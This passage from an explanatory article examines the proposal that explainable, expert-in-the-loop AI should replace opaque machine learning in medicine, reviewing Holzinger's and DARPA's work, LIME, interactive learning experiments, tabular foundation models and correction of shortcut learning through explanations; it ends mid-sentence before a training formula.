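# Explainable AI and the human in the loop in high-stakes decisions

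## The proposal that explainable AI should succeed machine learning

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a field of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. It drew wide attention from about 2016. By then, programs that learn from data had become accurate enough for hospitals, banks and courts to want them, but so complex that their engineers could not follow how they reached a particular answer. Some researchers, especially in medical informatics, went beyond asking for explanations and proposed that explainable systems with an expert involved should replace machine learning that runs by itself in high-stakes work, where an error seriously harms someone.

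### A warning the doctor does not believe

An invented case introduces most of the terms. A hospital uses a program that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A warning appears on the record of a man two days out of surgery, giving an 82 per cent chance of sepsis within twelve hours. The doctor has just examined him, thinks he looks well, and would rather not start antibiotics.

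Engineers had already gathered the records of tens of thousands of earlier patients, each with the patient's measurements and a note of whether sepsis followed. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm used them to adjust a large set of numbers until the formula made from those numbers gave high values for the patients who had developed sepsis and low values for the rest. The finished formula is the model, and it was made without anybody writing down a rule about sepsis. The 82 per cent it gives for the new patient is its prediction.

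How much the doctor can find out about the 82 per cent depends on the kind of model. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. It might be a scoring sheet that assigns points for a heart rate above 110 and for a rising white-cell count, with a table that converts the total into a probability. A deep neural network passes the measurements through many layers of weighted sums and can have millions of weights. The doctor could read every weight and still not understand why the network gave 82 per cent. Such a model is opaque, and commonly called a black box, because a competent user cannot follow the path from input to output, even if nobody is hiding anything. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), the source of much of the proposal, pointed out in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* that even someone who understands the mathematics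 of these networks will find no explicit statement of knowledge inside them.

Engineers who want to keep an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced by a separate step after training. The standard example is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. In a medical case, LIME starts from the patient's full record, *x*, and rewrites it in a reduced form, *x′*, that a person can read, such as a list of findings that are present or absent. It then makes many altered copies, collects the opaque model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model *g*, such as a short weighted sum, to those predictions, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the real patient. The doctor reads *g*, a second model that imitates the first for cases similar to this patient's, and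 may do so well or badly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

Suppose the explanation gives the rising white-cell count as the main reason for the alarm. The doctor knows that the man had a steroid that morning, that steroids can raise the count on their own, and that the program has no access to the drug chart. Together, the explanation and the doctor's knowledge provide a good reason to set the warning aside. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* similarly says that explanations should help pathologists judge whether to rely on the system, especially when they disagree with it. It also warns that post-hoc explanations are simplified approximations, which can mislead users who do not know where the approximation breaks down. If falling blood pressure actually drove the prediction, the doctor would have dismissed a sound warning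 because the explanation was wrong.

A doctor can take part when a decision is made, or months earlier, by correcting the algorithm while it learns. During training, the doctor might indicate that two patients belong together or that a measurement is unreliable on a particular ward. Researchers use the phrase "human in the loop" for both roles, meaning a person whose input can change what the system learns or what the final decision is. The two roles have little in common, and a system may involve only one of them, as when an expert helps train a model that then runs unattended, or when a doctor can veto the decisions of a model that no doctor helped to build.

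### Readable rules, then opaque statistics

Expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that dominated medical applications in the 1970s and 1980s, used rules that specialists had supplied by hand. They reasoned with symbols a person could read, so they could print the steps behind each conclusion. MYCIN, the best-known medical example, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, a task close to the sepsis doctor's. Clinicians never used it in routine care. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) suspect that this was because it was a stand-alone system and its knowledge base took so much work to maintain.

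The general complaint against expert systems was that the world is less certain than their rules. Goebel, Chander and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable AI*, call the systems' handling of uncertainty primitive and add that the systems could not learn. MYCIN's builders had tried to address uncertainty, and in 1975 Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published a model of inexact reasoning in medicine. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account of a US defence research programme, recall that expert systems' explanations also fell short of what users needed, since a summary of a system's inner workings is not an adequate explanation. The transparency that AI is said to have lost was therefore more modest than later papers can make it sound, because people could read an early system's reasoning but often needed more than that.

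Statistical models that learned probabilities from large data sets handled uncertainty far better than earlier systems, but people could no longer read them. Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2017 that in language processing, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules, which were brittle but open to inspection, and neural networks had then replaced those methods. These networks represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, none of which has a meaning a person can name. In medicine, the most prominent example was a 2017 network that classified skin cancer about as well as dermatologists did. The proposal's first papers are concerned with image classifiers of that generation and game-playing programs such as AlphaGo.

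One of the first large responses came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency formulated an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), went out in August 2016. The users Gunning and Aha describe are military rather than medical: an intelligence analyst who has to weed out false alarms from a program's recommendations, and an operator who must decide which missions to hand to an autonomous vehicle. For both, an explainable system was meant to give its rationale, show its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future.

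In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA expected three approaches. A team could alter deep networks to make their internal features more meaningful, train interpretable models from the start, or leave an opaque model unchanged and infer an approximate explanation from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does.

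### How Holzinger came to explanation

Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, came to the same subject through the human role in training AI. In *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), he recalls a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University where he proposed adding human intervention to AI applications. The response disappointed him. He says researchers at the time wanted everything fully automatic.

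In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, Holzinger (2016) argued that automatic learning works best with large data sets, which medicine often lacks. One of his examples is CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes, for which he gives a figure of 5 cases per 100,000 people. For such problems he recommended interactive machine learning, in which the algorithm adjusts step by step to a person's feedback during training. He distinguished it from three more familiar arrangements in which people at most prepare the data and check the results. He acknowledged that there was hardly any quantitative evidence that interactive algorithms were effective, and practically none on how the interaction might improve them.

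The 2016 paper raises explanation only indirectly. Holzinger hoped that including an expert in the learning process would replace the black box with a glass box. He also noted that doctors often diagnose very reliably without being able to state their rules. This later became awkward, but he saw it as an advantage, since an algorithm that learned by interacting with doctors might pick up knowledge that nobody could have written into an expert system.

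By the end of 2017, Holzinger and colleagues had shifted their emphasis to explanation. They held that AI's inability to explain its results to human experts limited its usefulness, particularly in medicine. Where a system supplements or even overrules a professional's judgement, they argued, the professional must be able to retrace how it reached its decision. This requirement did not rule out automatic learning or oblige systems "to explain everything all the time", as long as people could retrace a result when they asked to. Holzinger and colleagues also warned against assuming that humans can explain their own decisions, since experts are sometimes unable or unwilling to do so. In 2016 that had been a reason to let experts teach by interaction, but here it raises the question of why a machine should have to meet a standard that human experts often miss.

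In 2019, Holzinger and colleagues clarified that the standard they had in mind was the explanation one physician gives another in a medical report, as distinct from a teacher's explanation to a student or a scientific one. To show what such an explanation contains, they asked an experienced pathologist to justify a diagnosis of alcoholic liver inflammation from tissue slides. He gave about a dozen findings, including the preserved architecture of the liver and an estimate that fatty change took up 30 per cent of the tissue area. His general checklist for reading liver slides was several times longer. He had learned through training and experience to give the findings different weights and to relate them causally. Software that highlights the influential part of an image supplies much less, so Holzinger and colleagues called for a measure of how well an explanation gives its particular user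 a causal understanding, which they named causability.

Holzinger's tutorial that September, *From Interactive ML to Explainable AI* (2019), followed the route he had taken himself, from automatic learning to the human in the loop and then to methods of explanation. Even then, he claimed only that people are "sometimes" needed in the loop. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, extended the idea to systems that an expert can ask why a result came out as it did and what would have happened if the inputs had been different.

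### The argument in six premises

None of these papers lays the argument out step by step. Reconstructed from all of them, it runs as follows:

1. In high-stakes fields, learning needs expert input.
2. The most accurate models are opaque.
3. Accuracy without reasons is not enough.
4. Engineers can extract the true reasons for an output from a model, or build them into it.
5. People who receive those reasons decide better.
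6. A person should therefore stay in the loop.

If all six hold, explainable systems with a person in the loop should succeed automatic machine learning wherever errors are costly.

Premise 1, that learning needs expert input, is a claim about training. It rests on the scarcity of medical data and on problems too large for a computer to search exhaustively. It would not apply to a common disease with a million good records.

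Holzinger's papers and DARPA's state premise 2 in almost the same words. They describe an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They qualify the claim with "often", and Gunning and Aha label their chart of the trade-off notional, meaning that it doesn't plot measurements. Holzinger's papers also cite an interpretable model by Rich Caruana and colleagues whose accuracy on hospital data was comparable to that of the best opaque models.

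There are several arguments for wanting reasons as well as accuracy (premise 3). Goebel and colleagues use a picture from a well-known 2015 review of deep learning. A network captioned it as a dog sitting on a hardwood floor, but the dog is lying down, half under a bed. The usual fix is to retrain the network with more pictures of sitting and lying dogs, which may or may not work. Anyone can see that the caption is wrong, but a mistaken prediction of prostate cancer looks just like a correct one, so the doctor needs to see the evidence for it.

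Another argument for the proposal concerns causation. Holzinger and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl on patients who took a medicine and recovered faster, perhaps only because they were people who could afford it. A model could predict recovery quite accurately from who took the medicine and still be useless for deciding whom to treat. From 2017, Holzinger also relied heavily on European data-protection law to support the proposal.

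Premise 4 must specify *true* reasons, because in the sepsis case a plausible falsehood misleads the doctor. It also combines a claim about building reasons in, which means using an interpretable model, with one about extracting them, which means relying on post-hoc explanation. Either claim could be true without the other. In 2017, Holzinger and colleagues identified one difficulty with extraction. If engineers train a second network to write explanations for the first, there is no guarantee that its reasons are related to the ones the first network used.

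DARPA planned to test whether people then decide better (premise 5). Its teams were to have users do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not give any, and to measure understanding, performance and trust. The agency wanted users to trust a system appropriately, knowing when to rely on it and when to doubt it. The 2019 Graz paper describes explanation as enhancing medical professionals' trust, which is a different aim because a doctor can trust a system more without making better decisions.

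The need for expert input supports involving a person in training the algorithm, and the value of reasons supports involving one when the decision is made. Either of these arguments for keeping a person in the loop (premise 6) could fail without the other. The case also does not depend entirely on better decisions, since a patient might have a right to reasons even if reasons made no doctor more accurate. The concession that experts often cannot explain themselves helps premise 1, because knowledge that nobody can write down has to reach the algorithm some other way. But it weighs against premise 3, because patients already accept good diagnoses from doctors who cannot say how they made them.

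### Two readings of "successor"

How much would change if explainable AI succeeded machine learning depends on what "succeed" means. On a strong reading, explainable systems replace opaque ones, so a hospital would switch off its neural network and install a model that doctors can understand. On a weak reading, explanation is added to machine learning, so the hospital would keep its network and run an explanation tool such as LIME alongside it.

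The plainest version of this proposal comes from DARPA. In *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the agency's deputy director, Highnam (2018), divided the history of AI into three waves, each with a one-word motto: "describe" for the handcrafted knowledge of the 1960s to 1980s, "recognize" for machine learning from the 1990s on, and "explain" for an emerging wave of systems that reason in context. Five months later, in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) told a US Senate subcommittee that the agency was funding more than 24 programmes to push beyond second-wave machine learning. Yet the same testimony describes the explainable AI programme as an effort to create machine learning techniques that yield explainable models and keep their accuracy, and it lists firmer foundations for second-wave technology among the agency's aims. In Highnam's view,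 the real breakthrough would come when machines acquired common sense.

Holzinger and his co-authors also wavered. The subtitle of *Current Advances, Trends and Challenges of Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* (Holzinger, Kieseberg and colleagues, 2018), "From Machine Learning to Explainable AI", suggests succession, but in the paper they look forward to a "fruitful marriage" of logical and statistical methods. In the 2017 paper, they say they are not calling for a ban on automatic learning, but they doubt that deep networks can be easily interpreted at all, and they see combining neural networks with explicit knowledge bases as the only way forward for medical text. Such hybrids fall between the two readings, because they keep the learning but would not leave an opaque network as it is.

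Even under the strong reading, explainable AI would replace only some machine learning. A scoring sheet that an algorithm has fitted to patient records is a product of machine learning, so a hospital that replaced every opaque model with an interpretable one would still be using it. Only Highnam's third wave, in which machines reason in context, points to a different kind of system.

The readings also depend on different premises. The weak reading needs extraction to work, because a hospital that keeps its network has only the post-hoc explanation to rely on, and an unfaithful explanation would leave the doctor worse informed than before. The strong reading does not need extraction, but premise 2 counts against it, because the greater the accuracy advantage of opaque models, the more patients the hospital would misjudge by switching its network off.

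## Letting an expert steer the algorithm while it learns

The claim that learning in high-stakes fields needs expert input is older than Holzinger's interest in explanation, and it could be true even if explanations were useless. In 2016 Holzinger defined interactive machine learning as any algorithm that exchanges information with agents, which can be human, and can use the exchange to improve how it learns. Taken literally, this definition includes an algorithm that gets its feedback from another program. His comparison of four ways to train a model shows more clearly what he wanted from the human.

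In unsupervised learning, the algorithm groups patient records that have no diagnoses attached. The expert at most adjusts its settings and checks the groups at the end. In supervised learning, which produced the sepsis model, people label each record with the right answer and may choose which measurements the algorithm uses. In semi-supervised learning, they label only some of the records, and the algorithm extends those labels to similar ones. In interactive learning, the expert intervenes during training. A doctor might change, step by step, how the algorithm measures the distance between two patients or how heavily it weighs each kind of error.

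Other researchers define interactive machine learning differently. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, count any system whose users repeatedly supply training input, inspect the results and comment on them. Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, sort the methods by who is in control: the system in active learning, the human expert in machine teaching, and both together in interactive learning. Holzinger treated active learning as one of the roots of his own approach.

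### Labels, preferences and requests

Active learning saves expert time by letting the algorithm select the cases to label. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unlabelled records and a specialist who needs ten minutes for each. The program trains a first model on a handful of labelled records and uses it to predict labels for the rest. It then selects a record whose label should improve the model most, often one with a prediction near 50 per cent. The specialist labels that record, and the program retrains the model and repeats the process.

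In the ideal case, where one measurement alone decides the diagnosis, the program only has to find the cut-off. It can ask the specialist to label the middle record, use the answer to rule out half the range, and repeat, reaching the cut-off after about ten labels instead of a thousand. Real diagnoses depend on many measurements and specialists make mistakes, so the reduction is smaller in practice.

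Holzinger's example of active learning comes from drug design. Chemists want to find the few compounds in a large collection that bind to a target molecule. After each batch of tests, an algorithm fits a boundary between the compounds that bind and those that don't, and uses it to select the next batch. The labels come from a biochemical test, so the loop involves no human judgement.

Preference learning does depend on judgement. A doctor may be unable to score a treatment that shrinks a tumour but causes severe nausea, and still be able to say which of two outcomes is better. The method assumes that each option has a hidden value *f* for the doctor, and that every judgement adds a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The doctor prefers option *r* to option *c* whenever *r*'s value plus its error comes out higher. Since the difference between two independent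 errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, the probability of that choice is

P(*r* preferred to *c*) = Φ( [*f*(*r*) − *f*(*c*)] / (√2 σ) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. (Holzinger's printed version leaves out the *f*s.) If *r* is worth 7, *c* is worth 5 and σ is 2, the fraction is 2/2.83, or 0.71, and the doctor chooses *r* about 76 times in 100. A more consistent doctor, with a σ of 1, would choose it 92 times in 100. Training runs the calculation backwards. The program records the choices, finds values of *f* that make them likely, and then offers another pair, selected to find the best option in as few questions as possible.

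This has become the most widely used form of interactive learning. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a notable example. In this method, developers train large language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers use it mainly to convey what people want from an answer, whereas Holzinger was mainly concerned with a shortage of data.

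People can also intervene in clustering, which sorts records into groups without labels, because they can often see that a group is wrong without knowing where every record belongs. Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski (2013) built a method around this limited ability in *Local algorithms for interactive clustering*. The program starts from an existing grouping and arranges all the records in a tree that joins the most similar ones first. The user can ask it to split a group or merge two. To split a group, the program cuts it at the point in the tree where its members first separate. To merge two groups, it finds the deepest branch that holds enough members of both and joins those members, leaving stray records out. Every other group stays as it was.

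Awasthi and colleagues proved a limit on the number of requests, provided that the right grouping fits the similarities in the data. The user needs one split for every extra category mixed into a group, and at most 2(δ + *k*) log *n* merges, where *n* is the number of records, *k* the number of groups and δ the number of surplus fragments. The base of the logarithm is 1/(1 − η), where η is the share of each merged group that belongs together and must exceed one half. With 1,000 records, ten groups, five surplus fragments and an η of 0.9, the limit is 2 × 15 × 3, or 90 merges.

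The method cleanly split 19 of 20 faulty groups of Google business listings, while the best of three alternatives cleanly split 13. The test of the full cycle used posts from 20 internet newsgroups, and a computer that had the correct grouping generated the requests. When about half the posts started in the wrong group, some runs came close to the correct grouping but never reached it. When 95 per cent started in the right group and the researchers had removed outliers, the method often needed fewer than a hundred requests. Holzinger called the evidence for this method strong. It is good evidence about the algorithm, but neither test measured how reliably people notice a faulty group.

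### The argument from hard searches

Holzinger had a more ambitious reason for involving people than reducing the need for labels. Many problems in health informatics are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of one of them would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that no one has managed to solve quickly. The number of possible answers typically grows very quickly with the size of the problem. He argued that an expert can narrow the search by picking out promising candidates, so that the problem "reduces greatly in complexity".

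One of his examples is subspace clustering, where patients may form meaningful groups on some measurements but not others. With 30 measurements, there are over a billion combinations to consider. He compared the task to sorting cars in a showroom, which a technician might do by cylinder capacity and a mother of three by luggage space. Another is protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. He pointed to Foldit, an online game whose players fold proteins by hand.

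Holzinger's last example is anonymising patient records. A hospital that wants *k*-anonymity must blur or delete details until every record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others, and doing this with the least loss of information is NP-hard. The safety of the result depends on what an attacker might already know about the patients. Holzinger thought that a person familiar with the local population could judge this best.

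Physics determines a protein's shape, so a Foldit player only helps find an existing answer faster, and a better program could make the player unnecessary. The technician and the mother, however, are deciding what counts as a good grouping. A faster computer would not help them, because there is no right answer until someone says what the grouping is for.

### Experiments with a person in the loop

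Holzinger's group tested the search argument on the travelling salesman problem, a standard NP-hard problem that involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With a fixed starting point, 14 cities can be visited in 6,227,020,800 different orders. The group used ant colony optimisation, a family of algorithms from the 1990s modelled on how ants find short paths to food.

The program sends out simulated ants that each build a tour city by city. It scores every road from the current city as τ × (1/*d*)^β, where *d* is the road's length and τ is its "pheromone", a number the program stores for that road. An ant either takes the road with the highest score or draws one at random in proportion to the scores. After each round, the program reduces the pheromone a little and adds some to the roads of the best tour so far. With β set to 3, as in the group's first experiments, a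 road half as long as another scores eight times as high if both have equal pheromone. A person could make the two scores equal by multiplying the longer road's pheromone by eight.

Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2016), in *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, let a person change the pheromone by hand on a map of 14 cities in Burma. Without help, 20 ants were unlikely to find the shortest tour within 250 rounds. When a person strengthened the pheromone on the road between cities 1 and 10 at a few points during the run and weakened it on the surrounding roads, the program would probably find that tour. The group did not report how many runs they did, and doubling both the ants and the rounds also improved the odds. The strengthened road belongs to the shortest tour, which was already known for this map. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct hint can help, but not that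 people can supply one when nobody knows the answer.

A year later, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2017), in *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems*, no longer let people alter the pheromone, which they could flood, and instead let them set the probabilities of an ant's next move directly. In the worked example, an ant in city C would go to A with a probability of 30 per cent, to B with 40, to D with 10 and to E with 20. The user sets B to 50 per cent and E to 10, and the program shares the remaining 40 per cent between A and D in their old ratio of three to one, so they stay at 30 and 10. This makes the intervention easy to follow, but the paper reports no measured gain from it.

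The group then turned the problem into a computer game. In 95 games, 26 students steered a snake across a map to eat apples as fast as possible, without realising that they were guiding an algorithm. Each apple stood for a city, and whenever the snake ate one, the program multiplied by five the pheromone on the road the snake had just travelled. For comparison, the group also ran the same algorithm without a player for every game. The tours with human input were shorter on all three maps. The differences were statistically significant but small, at about 2.5, 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the average length. The combination also beat the students' own routes, so the students and the program each contributed something.

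Holzinger and colleagues chose the factor of five by trial and error, after doubling the pheromone had made no significant difference. More importantly, they did not compare the human guidance with an automatic hint. They had cited research in which most of the moves people made went to the nearest city. A program can instantly produce a route by that rule and strengthen its roads in the same way. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the gain came from human insight or from giving the ants any sensible route to start from.

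In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, a study at Aalto University, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) asked 21 participants to help a program find the highest point of a curve that only the participants could see. The program used Bayesian optimisation, which maintains an estimate of the curve with a margin of uncertainty. At each step it asked about the point where estimate and uncertainty together were greatest, and the participant gave it a height. Participants were free to exaggerate, and their false answers were partly why they helped, because an inflated height could send the search away from a minor peak towards unexplored ground.

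The heights participants gave differed from the true heights by an average of about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The program found higher points, and found them sooner, than when it received only true heights, and only two of the 21 participants did worse than that baseline. Participants could see the answer, which gave them a great advantage over any doctor. The result still matters for medicine, because a program that records an expert's steering as measurements will fill its data with errors. In a small pilot, participants who could not see the program's estimate and its uncertainty steered much less well, so useful steering may depend on understanding what the algorithm is doing.

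### Does a hint make a hard problem easier?

NP-hardness is a property of a whole problem, across cases of every size, so a hint about one map does not change it. The 14-city map is easy because it is small enough for a standard exact method to find the shortest tour in a few million steps. Holzinger and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they wrote in 2017 that a doctor in the loop can help solve problems that "otherwise would remain NP-hard". A person would make the problem easier in theory only by giving the right hint every time, for cases of any size.

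Holzinger also stated a weaker version of the claim, that people can help find answers good enough to use. That is quite possible, but automatic shortcuts can do the same, so a human helper has to beat them. That standard is very high in travelling salesman problems. Holzinger and colleagues judged that human intuition works best with between 10 and 150 cities, because people lose the overview beyond that. Their paper also mentions a tour through 1,904,711 cities that a researcher had computed with an automatic method.

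Human input is also hard to replicate. Another laboratory can copy an algorithm and a data set but not a particular pathologist, and Holzinger suspected that automatic methods dominated the field partly because they were easier to evaluate and so quicker to publish. Six years later, Wondimu and colleagues still listed subjectivity as a source of bias in evaluations. Psychologists deal with this problem by testing many people, as in the snake game experiment, but expert time is expensive, and 26 liver pathologists are far harder to recruit than 26 students. This helps explain why the shortage of quantitative evidence that Holzinger acknowledged in 2016 has been slow to disappear.

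### Protein folding and small data sets since 2016

In 2011 Foldit players built a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus that helped crystallographers work out its structure, which had eluded them for more than a decade. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind neural network that predicts protein structures without a person steering it, won a blind prediction contest, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

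AlphaFold exploits regularities in the proteins that evolution has produced, which are a tiny and orderly part of the cases covered by the proofs that protein folding is hard in general. Those proofs still hold, but it was always unsound to infer that a problem needs a human because it is NP-hard. Human expertise still mattered to AlphaFold, but as data, in the many thousands of structures that laboratories had determined over five decades.

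This approach does not work when there is little data, and Holzinger's other argument concerned small data sets. Since 2016, researchers have found a way to bring in general experience without a doctor. TabPFN, first released in 2022, is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. A hospital gives the trained network records of its own patients with known outcomes, along with a new patient's record, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without further training.

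The first version of TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second was the first model of its kind to outperform carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees, large collections of small decision trees that had been the usual choice for tables for decades. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, the company that develops the network, reports that version 2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular version of those trees, on every small or medium-sized classification data set when both ran on default settings. Version 3.5 appeared in September 2026 and accepts a million rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that it ranks first among 89 methods on the main benchmark for tables.

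Medical researchers have taken up these models quickly. *Beyond IID* (2026) cites applications including the risks of surgery, the progression of Alzheimer's disease and the spread of breast cancer into nearby vessels. But the models' advantage is less clear in medicine than on the general benchmarks. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes data set against 0.828 for XGBoost, and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart data set, but both leads were smaller than the reported spread of the results. On two large collections of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scored lower than XGBoost, with 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU.

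A doctor also needs the probabilities to be right, so that about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent fall ill. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using a simulation in which the researchers knew the true risks. Moving a model to a different hospital also remains difficult. Prior Labs found that tuned conventional networks still did best on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital's patients, although version 3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

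Holzinger's statement that supervised learning needs large data sets is therefore much weaker than it was. A hospital with 800 patients can get a respectable model in seconds, and an interactive system now has to improve on that model. The benchmarks compare automatic methods only with one another, so they don't test whether a doctor's input would help.

A recent attempt to use an expert's input in training shows how it can fail. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues tried to identify the genetic subtype of a breast cancer from images of tissue. A program first coloured each image by tissue type, and a pathologist corrected 19 of the coloured images. The researchers added these to a training set of roughly 540 and trained image classifiers with network designs from 2015 and 2016. With four subtypes, accuracy rose from 34 to 39 per cent, but F1, a measure that penalises poor performance on the rarer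 subtypes, fell from 0.24 to 0.18. With three subtypes, accuracy fell from 43 to 33 per cent, but the researchers had also switched networks, so the corrections may not have caused the drop. Almost half the images belonged to one subtype. If the test images had the same mix, a program that always named that subtype would have been more accurate than all four models.

Nineteen corrections from one person were probably too few to make much difference. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues suggest a deeper reason: the task is very hard for pathologists too. Doctors identify these subtypes by measuring the activity of 50 genes, which a pathologist cannot see by looking at the tissue. Expert input can only improve a model if the expert knows something relevant that isn't in the data.

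### What experts know that the data lack

Rare diseases are still a reason to involve experts, but fewer diseases qualify than in 2016. At Holzinger's figure of 5 in 100,000, Germany would have about 4,000 people with CADASIL, the inherited disease he used as his example. That is more than enough for a pretrained model if somebody gathers their records from all the hospitals that treat them. For a disease with 30 known patients, even all the records would be too few, and the artificial tables used for pretraining contain no facts about the disease. A specialist who understands the biology can say which measurements ought to matter and which patterns must be accidents. A language model could also supply some of this knowledge, since much of it is in the medical literature that such models learn from.

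Experts also know things that nobody has recorded. A doctor may know that one ward's thermometers read low, or that a change in billing rules altered the diagnoses in last year's files. Such facts affect many patients, so it makes sense to build them into the model during training. But an expert steering the model months earlier could not have included the steroid that the sepsis patient had that morning. Unrecorded context of this kind is a reason to have a doctor present when the hospital uses the prediction, whoever trained the model.

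Somebody still needs to choose the goal, as much as in 2016. Whether two patients belong in the same group depends on whether the hospital is choosing drugs or planning beds, and an algorithm can't discover from the records how much nausea a smaller tumour is worth. This applies to a common disease with a million good records as much as to a rare one, so it supports human input well beyond the small data sets where Holzinger thought it most necessary. An expert doesn't have to watch every step of training, because people can state a goal in advance or express it through a series of comparisons. The doctor also isn't always the right person to ask, since a model fitted to one oncologist's preferences would apply that oncologist's view of nausea to every patient, including those who would have chosen differently.

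## Correcting a model through its explanations

Suppose most of the pneumonia cases in a set of chest X-rays came from an intensive-care unit whose machine prints a small marker in the corner of each image. A network trained on these images can score well just by detecting the marker. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection with it, and a network that relies on it will fail at a hospital with a different machine. Having a radiologist label another thousand images from the same unit won't fix this, because the marker predicts the correct labels about as well as the lungs do. The radiologist needs a way to tell the algorithm that the marker is irrelevant.

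Several research groups have tried to let experts correct a model through its explanations. The system shows which parts of the input led to its answer, the expert corrects the reasons as well as the answer, and the system retrains on both corrections. In ordinary active learning, by contrast, the expert supplies labels without seeing what the model has learned from them.

### Sorting email by its words

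In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested an early version of the idea on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to teach an email program to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The program used naive Bayes, a simple method that judges a message by how often its words have appeared under each topic. Forty participants saw the words behind each prediction and could add words, delete them or drag a bar to change their importance. The other 37 could only label messages.

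Dragging a bar adds imaginary occurrences of a word to the training data. Suppose the hockey messages contain 100 words, the program tracks 50 different words, and "goalie" has not appeared yet. Every word starts with one imaginary occurrence, so the probability of "goalie" in a hockey message is (0 + 1)/(100 + 50), or 0.7 per cent. A user who raises the imaginary count to ten increases this to 10/159, or 6.3 per cent, without needing to find any messages about goalies.

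Participants who could correct the program's reasons ended with better programs than those who could only label messages, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.77. They also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the program worked, and they labelled an average of only 47 messages each, against 182 in the other group. But the program started the session with only ten words, and the label-only group had no way to add more. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the programs on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's programs scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87.

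The label-only group was never ahead after the same number of actions, so correcting reasons was more efficient per action. But people who could label a message in seconds made up the difference by labelling more. A specialist who needs ten minutes per record cannot do that, so the method looks more promising in medicine than the final scores suggest. However, the participants had an advantage over many doctors, because anyone who knows the two sports can tell which words belong to hockey.

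### Marking the wrong reasons

Naive Bayes is simple enough for users to see exactly what it does. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) extended the approach to opaque models and called it explanatory interactive learning. In its method, CAIPI, the program selects an unlabelled case, predicts its label and uses LIME to list the few features that mattered most. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, such as the marker on the X-ray, the user points it out.

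The program then turns this correction into training data. It makes several copies of the X-ray that differ only in the marker, which it replaces or randomises, and gives them all the same label. With three irrelevant features and five copies for each, one correction adds fifteen images. Because the marker now varies while the label stays the same, the marker predicts the label less well.

Teso and Kersting tested this on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade matched the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A small neural network reached 48 per cent accuracy on the test pictures without corrections, 82 per cent with one altered copy of every training picture, and 85 per cent with three or five. The corrections came from a computer programmed to always treat the patch as irrelevant, so the experiment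 measured the effect of perfect corrections but did not test whether people would supply them.

A questionnaire suggests that people can at least notice when a model's reasons are wrong. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated program learning to classify tiny black-and-white images, and told them the correct rule. Without explanations, 35 per cent believed that the program had learned the rule. This rose to 65 per cent when its explanations came to highlight the right pixels and fell to 12 per cent when they did not, although the predictions were the same. A radiologist checking a heat map seldom has such a simple rule to compare it with.

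A penalty during training can achieve the same end without extra copies. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks to make the following total as small as possible:

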